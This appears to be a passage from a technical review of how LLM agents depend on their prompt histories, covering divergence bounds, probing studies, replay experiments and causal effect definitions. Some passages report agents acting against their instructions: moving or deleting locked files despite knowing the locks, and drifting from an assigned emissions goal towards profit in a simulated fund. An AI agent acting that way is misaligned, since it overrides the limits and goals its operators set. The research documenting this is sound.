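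So a small divergence guarantees a small change in behaviour, but a large divergence can also occur with a small change. The inequality also holds between the average divergence and the average total variation. If the STAPO agent's average divergence of 0.92 nats in ALFWorld was measured over whole responses, the average total variation is at most 0.68. If it is an average per token, the bound applies only to the choice of the next token.

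For a whole episode, it is better to add up the divergences first and take the square root once. Suppose an agent's divergence averages 0.001 nats per step over episodes of 50 steps. Applying the bound to each step and adding the results gives 1.12, which is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Adding the divergences first gives 0.05 nats for the episode and a bound of 0.16. The bound applies to the probability of any event, including success, so an agent that always received the ablated prompt could have a success rate at most 16 percentage points lower. To guarantee a loss of no more than 5 points, the divergence would have to be at most 0.005 nats for the entire episode. The averages in STAPO's tables are far too large for such a guarantee.

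### Reasons for a low score

The average divergence is never smaller than the mutual information, so a low value is good evidence that the history's content had little influence *beyond what the ablated prompt still contains*. The list of available actions may already show what happened earlier, as with the egg at the microwave, in which case the history adds nothing at that step.

A single line can also have a low leave-one-out score because another line repeats the same fact. Removing the whole history largely avoids this problem.

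Many steps also have only one sensible action. Goyal and colleagues give the example of a T-shaped maze with a possible goal at each end of the crossbar. The agent should move up the stem whichever goal it has, and it needs to know the goal only at the junction. An agent that follows its goal perfectly will therefore have a divergence near zero at every step but one. If the stem is long, its average score will be close to that of an agent that ignores the goal. The two can be told apart by looking at the distribution of scores over steps, or by checking the steps where different goals or histories call for different actions.

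The agent has not failed in any of these cases. In other cases, the information reaches the model and would be useful, but it affects the action too little.

### Information that does not reach the action

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) looked for such information inside three open models. The tasks were WebShop and a 5×5 grid with obstacles, in which the agent sees only the four neighbouring cells but keeps a memory of those it has already seen. The agents often repeated actions in loops. In the grid, between 32.5% and 81.2% of episodes contained a loop of two alternating actions.

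To find out what information the models' activations contained, they trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict a quantity from those activations. One probe recovered the known part of the map with very high accuracy. Another predicted how far the agent would be from its goal after each possible move, given the cells it had seen. For WebShop, they estimated the value of clicking a product by letting the model continue 40 times after the click, and trained a probe to pick the better of two products. They then compared the probes with the models' own choices.

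| Environment | Model | Model wrong, probe right | Model right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 58.3% | 1.8% |
| Grid | GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.1% |
| Grid | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 34.2% | 0.2% |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| WebShop | GPT-OSS-20B | 39.8% | 12.7% |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 39.8% | 9.5% |

In a large share of states, a probe could identify the better action from the model's activations even though the model chose a worse one. This does not show that the model itself had identified the better action. The probes learned from labelled examples of good and bad actions, and the models had no such training for these tasks, so part of the evaluation may happen in the probe. The grid results are more convincing than the WebShop results, because the probe also did well where the agent had to take a detour and simple distance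 to the goal was misleading. In WebShop, counting the words that a product shares with the shopping instruction was already a strong baseline.

Luo and colleagues also tried to make the models use this information. Changing the activations along the direction the probe found had small and inconsistent effects on the models' choices. A second edit, based on how activations normally differ between better and worse options, worked more reliably in later layers. When the probe chose the action and this edit pushed the model towards it, the success rate on 100 test maps rose from 14% to 30% for the smallest model, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59% to 68% for the larger Qwen model. The program also replaced moves into known obstacles with valid ones, which may explain some of the improvement.

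They did not ablate any prompts, so the divergence for these agents is unknown. KL divergence compares only outputs. If the model's activations contain the map but its choice of move does not depend on it, removing the history will produce a low divergence. The score would correctly show that the history did not affect the action, but it would not show that the model does not represent the history. In that case, a longer history or a better summary will not help the agent much, because the model already has the information and does not act on it.

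Mouseli and Moayedi found a similar gap by asking their models directly. They added the question "Is f currently locked?" to saved prompts, where f is a file's name, and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers. They measured accuracy as the chance that a locked file gets a higher score for "locked" than an unlocked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.99 for locks that had not changed since the prompt last stated them. But when it ran whole episodes without reasoning, 106 of its 112 violations involving log files concerned files that the prompt had described as locked and whose status had not changed since.

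Violations also continued when Mouseli and Moayedi inserted an accurate table of every file's lock and location just before the command. The violations fell from 49% to 32% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file, and from 40% to 16% of Qwen3.5-9B's. When the models used their own reasoning instead of the table, the rates were 6% and 4%. The table also made both models attempt more moves, so violations per prompt did not fall. A model can therefore have a fact in its prompt, answer questions about it correctly and still act against it.

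The answer and the action even depended on different parts of the prompt. The researchers ran a model on one version of a prompt but replaced some of its activations with those from another version, in which the file's lock was different. In the middle layers, the answer depended mostly on activations at the words of the question, while the action depended much more on activations in the earlier history. Asking an agent what it remembers is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what affects its actions.

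In other cases the history did influence the action, but in the wrong direction. Mouseli and Moayedi built 122 pairs of histories for Qwen3-8B that differed in whether a file started out locked or unlocked. A later event toggled the lock. Without reasoning, the model moved the file in 17 pairs when the file ended up locked and in only 4 when it ended up unlocked. Mutual information would correctly count this as dependence on the history, even though the model acted as if the toggle had not happened.

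## Checking the scores against the agent's behaviour

KL divergence and attribution scores describe what a model would do at one step of a recorded episode. An agent needs its goal or history only if it performs worse without them, which also depends on the rest of the episode. Each action changes the next observation, and both become part of the history behind later decisions, so later steps can amplify a small effect or erase a large one.

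The divergence can differ greatly from the effect on the outcome, as two examples with invented numbers show. Suppose the desklamp agent has two drawers left to search. It opens drawer 1 first with probability 0.9 when it has its history, and with probability 0.1 when the history is removed. The divergence is 1.76 nats, but two steps later the agent has searched both drawers either way. Now suppose an agent in WebShop is on a product page, and its history shows that it hasn't chosen a size. Removing the history raises the probability of clicking "Buy Now" from 0.05 to 0.15. The divergence is only 0.05 nats, but a purchase ends the episode, so one more run in ten fails.

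The effect of removing the history also depends on how long it is missing. Suppose an agent has just looked at cd 2 without success, and would look again with probability 0.9 without a record of the failure. If the record is missing for one step, the agent wastes at most one step. If it is missing throughout, the agent repeats the action nine times on average before trying something else. The divergence at the first step is the same in both cases.

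Chittepu and colleagues prove a bound showing that if the divergence over a whole episode is very small, the agent doesn't need the removed text. If the divergence is larger, we have to let the agent act to find out. There are three ways to do this, and those that take less compute can only settle narrower questions.

| Test | What the experimenter does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | removes part of the history at one step and samples the next action | a few responses per edit |
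| Replay | makes the same edit and lets the agent finish the episode | the rest of an episode per edit |
| Whole run | runs the agent without the history from start to finish | complete episodes on many tasks |

### Whether the next action changes

In *AGORA*, Zhang and Sun (2026) use the next-action test to decide which past steps a program can drop from an agent's prompt. For a given decision and past step, they query the agent's model at temperature 1.0, four times with the full record and four times without that step. They convert each answer to a standard form so that differences in wording don't count, then pair the answers up. The step's label is the fraction of pairs in which the two actions differ. They computed 21,523 labels from 1,244 episodes in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop.

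This test measures behaviour directly and needs no access to probabilities. But at temperature 1.0, two answers to the *same* prompt often differ too. With the probabilities from the earlier desklamp example (0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05), two samples under the full prompt differ 46.5% of the time. An irrelevant step would therefore get an average label of about 0.47 at that decision, and a label near zero at a decision where the agent is certain. The formula in Zhang and Sun's paper does not subtract this baseline. This may not matter much for their purpose, because the program mainly ranks past steps at the same decision, where they all share the baseline. Reporting how often a step matters would also require comparing pairs of answers to the full prompt and subtracting the rate at which they differ.

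Zhang and Sun trained a small model to predict the labels. Their program always keeps the task, the current observation and the two most recent steps, then fills the remaining space with the highest-scoring older steps. Across nine combinations of environment and model, agents earned about 92% of the average reward they earned with the full record. With the two most recent steps and no scoring, they earned 85%. Steps that change the next action are thus somewhat more useful to keep, but most of the performance came from the parts of the prompt that the program always keeps.

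### Whether a replay ends differently

A replay test restores a recorded run up to some step, edits the prompt there and lets the agent continue. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) ran 23,322 of these tests on a search agent based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which could search up to four times per HotpotQA question. In each test, they deleted one of the documents the agent had read at a step, then compared the new run with the original on the quality of the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns.

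The median effect of removing a document was zero on all three measures. On average, removing a document improved the answer by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 and added 0.13 turns. The effect on the answer varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.41. With the three measures combined, 36.9% of the deletions made the run worse.

One of their examples shows how a document can matter without containing the answer. The agent has to find the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii, who passed bills against global warming. It first finds a passage that names the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. It then searches for her name and finds her party in the next passage. The first passage could easily get a low leave-one-out score for the final answer, because by then the name also appears in the agent's second query and in the results.

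Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also gave each document, with only the question, to a separate reader model and measured whether it improved the reader's answer. The result had almost no correlation with the document's effect in the replays (−0.026). They call the 35.7% of documents that helped the agent but not the reader bridge documents. They point out that this figure adds little to the correlation. Only 3.3% of all documents helped the reader, so 35.6% would have fallen into this category even if the two measures were unrelated.

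Their explanation is that bridge documents supply names to search for. To support this, they report that names distinguishing relevant documents from irrelevant ones appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant documents. It remained unclear whether such names come from bridge documents in particular, because that result changed sign between the pilot and the full study.

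Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report no replays *without* a deletion, which is the main gap in the design. They ran the agent at temperature 0, which should make it choose the same words each time, but they acknowledge that this is only approximately true. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, cites a test by He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 responses to one prompt at temperature 0 included 80 different versions. The first 102 tokens were always the same, but the responses then diverged because the server grouped requests differently depending on its load, which slightly changed the arithmetic. If a replay differs from the original for this reason, the comparison counts the difference as an effect of the deleted document. Gains and losses in answer quality almost cancelled in *Bridge Evidence*, as would happen if many deletions had changed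 the agent's path at random. Unedited replays from the same steps would show how much of the spread is random variation.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues withdrew their interpretation that hard questions depend more on bridge documents. They had based it on the share of bridge documents, which rose from 22% among replays with two turns to 42% among those with four. But their measure counts extra turns as a sign that the deleted document had helped, so long replays automatically score higher. Grouping by the length of the original run would create the opposite bias, because the measure subtracts that length. Grouping the questions by something fixed before any run, such as HotpotQA's difficulty levels, would be safer.

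Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, show how quickly an altered run can diverge from the original. They studied an agent on live websites that chooses from a list of available actions. In some runs, they removed the agent's first choice of action from the list at the first step and ran the agent again. One step later, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs in only 28.1% of pairs, and the pages it had reached in the two runs shared about half of their words. Agreement was 22.2% after two steps and 27.3% after three.

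These figures also need care because the edit changed the current page's list of actions, not the history, and forced the agent to do something else at the first step. Live websites can also change between visits, and the table has no comparison with unedited reruns, so we don't know how often two identical runs would have agreed. The experiment does show that step-by-step comparison soon loses its meaning. At the second step the two agents are often on different pages, so a difference between their actions can no longer be attributed to the edit alone. Replays should therefore be compared by their results.

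In the same study, the history sometimes served as a backup for the action list. When Aghzal and colleagues corrupted the model's representation of the list, the agent's decision changed only if the list was its sole source. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element before and could recover it from its record of past actions. Deleting the history at such a step would probably have changed little, since the list would still have been intact.

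### Direct and total effects

An early step can influence the outcome directly or by changing what the agent does later. A replay measures both effects together. Mahale separates them using definitions from causal inference, and tests the definitions on an artificial four-step chain that has no language model and is simple enough to work out every effect by hand. Mahale has published a plan for an experiment on a real system but has not run the experiment.

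Each step in the chain takes the value 0 or 1. Steps $a_0$ and $a_2$ are coin flips that have no influence on anything. Step $a_1$ is also a coin flip, but it represents a decisive retrieval. Step $a_3$ is a tool call that usually acts on what the retrieval found: it copies $a_1$ if a random number $u_3$ between 0 and 1 is below 0.9, and does the opposite otherwise. The outcome depends equally on the two steps that matter:

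$$y = 0.5\,a_1 + 0.5\,a_3$$

In the recorded run, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are all 1, $u_3$ is 0.77 and the outcome is 1. To measure the effect of a step, one draws its action again from the same distribution and computes the average outcome. There are three ways to treat the steps that follow:

$$\mathrm{TE}_{\text{fresh}}(k) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y \mid a_k \text{ redrawn, later steps decide again with new random numbers}\,\big] - y$$

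$$\mathrm{TE}_{\text{same}}(k) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y \mid a_k \text{ redrawn, later steps decide again with the recorded random numbers}\,\big] - y$$

$$\mathrm{DE}(k) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y \mid a_k \text{ redrawn, later steps keep their recorded actions}\,\big] - y$$

Both versions of TE are total effects, and DE is the direct effect.

| Step | Role | Total effect, fresh numbers | Total effect, same numbers | Direct effect |
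|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | none | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_1$ | decisive retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| $a_2$ | none | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_3$ | tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With fresh random numbers, the useless step $a_0$ has the same total effect as the retrieval. After a change to $a_0$, the replay samples the retrieval again, so the average outcome falls from 1 to 0.5. Changing the retrieval itself also lowers the average to 0.5. Mahale proves that the two effects are equal for every possible recorded run, so collecting more data would not help. Likewise, when a real agent samples its actions, a replay from an irrelevant early step will often end differently because the agent makes every later decision again.

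Reusing the recorded random numbers solves this problem. When we change $a_0$, the retrieval's coin lands the same way as before, the tool call copies the result, and the outcome stays at 1. Changing the retrieval still lowers the average outcome to 0.5.

Another solution is to compare edited replays with unedited replays from the same step, instead of with the recorded run, and to use fresh random numbers in both. In this chain, the differences would be 0 for $a_0$ and $a_2$, −0.45 for the retrieval and −0.05 for the tool call. This method takes more runs, and it measures a step's average effect over the later randomness, not its effect in this particular run. But it doesn't require control over the random numbers, and commercial providers rarely offer that control.

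Even with access to the model, reusing random numbers may not make two runs pick the same token. A program usually divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all tokens in proportion to their probabilities, then picks the token whose section contains the random number. If an edit changes the probabilities, the boundaries shift and the same number may pick a different token. Mahale calculated how often two runs would still agree when the total variation between their distributions is 0.18. The best possible method makes them agree 82% of the time, but it needs both distributions at every draw. Reusing the number gave between 63% and 0.4% agreement, with the lowest rates for large vocabularies. These results come from artificial distributions, so the exact percentages may not hold for a language model.

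A step can influence the outcome even when its total effect is exactly zero and the random numbers stay fixed. In about one run in ten, $u_3$ is above 0.9 and the tool call takes the opposite value from the retrieval (0 when the retrieval is 1, and 1 when it is 0). The outcome is 0.5 either way, so the retrieval's total effect is zero. Its direct effect, measured by changing the retrieval while holding the tool call fixed, is still 0.25 in size, but the effect through the tool call cancels it.

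The cancellation is exact only because both paths have a weight of 0.5. If the retrieval had a weight of 0.6, its total effect in these runs would be 0.1 and its direct effect 0.3. Mahale gives a realistic example of opposing paths, in which a retrieved document supports approving an application but also causes a later check to raise a flag. An experimenter who saw only the small total effect might delete the document and be surprised when the check stopped working.

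The direct effect also has a weakness, because computing it for the retrieval means changing $a_1$ to 0 while keeping the tool call at 1, which the chain would produce only 10% of the time. KL divergence and attribution scores have a similar problem. Deleting step 10 from the prompt at step 35 leaves the actions from steps 11 to 34 in place, although the agent might have chosen others if step 10 had been different. The scores therefore resemble direct effects on one later action and omit any effect step 10 had through the steps in between.

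Even a correct set of effects can support more than one answer about which step was responsible. An earlier rule by Shah picks the latest step whose total effect is clearly not zero. In 60 simulated runs, this rule always chose the tool call, while picking the step with the largest effect under fixed random numbers gave the retrieval in 52. Mahale considers both answers defensible because the tool call settled the outcome and the retrieval determined what the tool call did.

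### Resampling a step or removing it

In all of these calculations, Mahale resamples a step's action instead of deleting the step. This avoids the out-of-distribution problem with deletion, because the agent could have taken the resampled action at that point.

Mahale admits that resampling cannot score a step whose action is certain. If the tool call always copies the retrieval, redrawing the call gives the same action every time, so all of its measured effects are zero even though half of the outcome depends on it. One should therefore report, next to each effect, how often resampling changed the action, because a zero effect doesn't show whether the step matters if the action never changed.

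This limit is serious for agents because reinforcement learning makes them more certain of their actions. Resampling therefore reveals less about the steps an agent has learned well, and nothing about any step at temperature 0. It also can't be used on the goal or the observations, because the agent doesn't choose them. The experimenter has to delete or replace their text instead, and swapping in a different goal or history is the closest equivalent to resampling.

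### Whether the agent succeeds without its history

The comparison that Zhang and Sun made between full records and the two most recent steps comes close to a whole-run test. It is also relevant to STAPO, whose ALFWorld agents seem to have had a window of the same length. These are the average rewards in ALFWorld, with 30 tasks for each model:

| Model | Full history | Last two steps only |
|---|---|---|
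| qwen3.5-flash | 0.767 | 0.600 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.300 | 0.233 |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.767 | 0.500 |

If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, this is 55 successes in 90 runs with the full history and 40 with the short one. The confidence intervals for single models overlap, but all three models succeeded more often with the full history. Older steps evidently helped these agents, and a divergence computed on a two-step window could not have shown that.

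An agent's success can fall even if it didn't need the removed information. Zhang and Sun also tested methods that delete single words or symbols that a language model can easily predict. One of these methods reduced the reward of qwen3.5-flash in ALFWorld to 0.033. Such methods tend to delete brackets, identifiers and verbs such as "click", and the agent then writes commands that the environment rejects. An agent without any history could fail similarly, because its past actions also serve as examples of how to write the next one. A swapped history would preserve these examples, so comparing it with an empty one would reveal this kind of failure.

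What an agent needs also depends on how it was trained. A model that always had a history in training may do badly without one, although it might have managed if it had been trained without one. The test therefore measures how much this agent needs its history and can't show whether the task itself requires one.

In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on long tasks in coding, office work, security and web use. After each step, a program deleted some or all of the agent's written reasoning from its history but kept all actions and observations. The agent then continued with the shortened history. The table shows the results on 80 tasks.

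| Reasoning deleted | Average score | Change in total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 | |
| 5%, at random | 68.0 | −53.5% |
| 10%, at random | 67.6 | −60.3% |
| 20%, at random | 67.6 | −43.8% |
| 40%, at random | 67.6 | −51.0% |
| All | 71.8 | −62.9% |

Deleting 5% of the reasoning cannot by itself halve the number of tokens, so the runs must have become much shorter or taken a different course. Wang and colleagues call this trajectory amplification. They argue that a small edit changes one decision, which changes the next observation, and so on until the agent finishes.

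That is plausible, but the table has no error bars, so it does not show how much the results would vary if the agent ran the same tasks again. The amount deleted also has no consistent relation to either column. The scores vary considerably between sets of tasks too. Wang and colleagues' method, which deletes the reasoning that is most predictable to a second model, raised the score by 19.5 points on the 20 web tasks in this set but lowered it by 2.2 points on all 70 web tasks in the benchmark. A second run with nothing deleted would help to show whether small deletions have large effects or the runs vary greatly anyway.

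The scores suggest that the agent did not need most of its old reasoning, but this does not extend to its actions and observations. On 40 tasks, Wang and colleagues tested sliding windows, which keep only the most recent part of the record.

| Record kept | Average score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 67.5 | 1.89 million |
| Window of 20 | 68.7 | 2.02 million |
| Window of 10 | 62.1 | 1.98 million |
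| Window of 5 | 56.4 | 2.95 million |

The shortest window lowered the score by 11 points and increased token use by 56%, perhaps because the agent had to look up lost information again. The best window length also seemed to depend on the type of task. With a window of 20, the score rose by 6.4 points for coding and fell by 4.3 for security, though the small number of tasks makes these differences uncertain.

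One could test whether the divergence predicts how much the agent needs its history by drawing equal numbers of high-scoring and low-scoring steps, removing the history at each, and letting the agent finish. If the divergence does predict this, removal should lower the success rate, relative to unedited replays, more at high-scoring steps than at low-scoring ones. With 200 replays in each of the four groups and success rates near 50%, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points for each success rate and 7 for the difference between the two effects of removal, so only a fairly strong relationship would be detectable.

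### Histories that make agents worse

An agent can depend heavily on its history and do worse because of it. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, agents chose which molecules or reactions to test next. The models with reasoning stayed closer to candidates already in their prompt than all the statistical methods except directed evolution, which deliberately changes one feature of the best candidate so far. Yet 92% of these models' reasoning texts mentioned exploring, and explicitly telling the models to explore had no effect.

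When the experimenters removed the list of past candidates from the agent's prompt, its choices more closely matched its stated intention to explore. The agent could still get the information in the list through a statistical tool, so this is good evidence that the raw list itself made the agent explore less. But the effects on performance were mixed, and staying close to known candidates may even help when the best candidates are similar to each other.

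Some tests may also miss this kind of dependence. The same paper discusses earlier work in which language models did no worse after the experimenters shuffled the results among past candidates. Shuffling leaves the same candidates in the prompt, so a model that tends to stay near them would behave much as before. Its behaviour would still depend on which candidates the record contains, though hardly at all on how well they did, so the models may have been using their data even though the result suggested they ignored it.

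In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues studied agents that drift from their assigned goal. The agent managed a simulated investment fund and had to minimise carbon emissions, but it first had to pursue profit for a while as a step towards that goal, then switch back. The longer it had pursued profit, the more it tended to keep doing so. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always returned to buying low-emission stocks, even after 64 steps, though in the hardest version it often failed to sell the others.

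The researchers then emptied the agent's context at the switch, leaving only the portfolio and the system prompt, which contained the goal, and the trend disappeared. Replacing the earlier steps with one repeated token of the same total length also reduced the drift in nearly all cases, so the distance from the goal to the current step was not the main cause. Arike and colleagues think that the agents were copying the pattern of their own past actions. When they replaced the agent's past messages with random strings, drift increased with the number of strings, but most of the correlations with the original drift were not statistically significant.

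They also let two models continue each other's histories. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a record by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks when continuing its own records, but sometimes did when continuing one by GPT-4o mini. Most of these differences were not significant either. All four models in the study date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. Still, the direction of the differences fits the bias towards repeated actions that Schmied and colleagues found in Gemma2. If an agent drifts because it repeats earlier actions, a high divergence would be a symptom of the problem, and rewarding it could make the drift worse.

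Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, found a similar pattern in games where each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone does better if all cooperate. They tested seven language models in four such games over 500 rounds. Giving the models a longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 pairings of model and game. Cooperation largely recovered when they replaced the visible history with invented records of cooperation and kept the prompt the same length, so the models were responding to what the history contained.

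This is not necessarily a failure. If the other players have behaved selfishly, a record of it is a good reason to stop trusting them, and an invented record of cooperation removes that reason. But according to a summary of *The Memory Curse in LLM Agents*, the models did not become more suspicious as cooperation declined. An analysis of 378,000 reasoning texts linked the decline to less thinking about future rounds. Training a model only on forward-looking reasoning reduced the problem, including in games it had not trained on. This suggests that the models could have used the same history better. Switching off the written reasoning often helped too, whereas Mouseli and Moayedi found that agents in the file system used their record better if they reasoned first.

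Other agents do worse when they lose their history. Short windows lowered success in ALFWorld and in the tasks of Wang and colleagues, and so did deleting old messages in *Plans Fade Fast*. The coding agents also succeeded less often when their notes were blank or swapped. In these tasks, the record holds facts that the agent cannot currently see, such as which cabinets are empty. In the fund simulation, the agent could look up its portfolio and the goal was in the system prompt, so the old steps added little except a pattern to copy.

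Smaller experiments by Wang and colleagues support this explanation. Deleting only the latest reasoning from a saved state lowered the agent's score from 0.872 to 0.760. Once the agent had written the relevant code to a file, deleting the reasoning behind it made no difference. In another test, they hid an earlier error message from the agent, which then spent an extra step running another command and getting the same error. When the message was left in its history, the agent went straight to editing the code.
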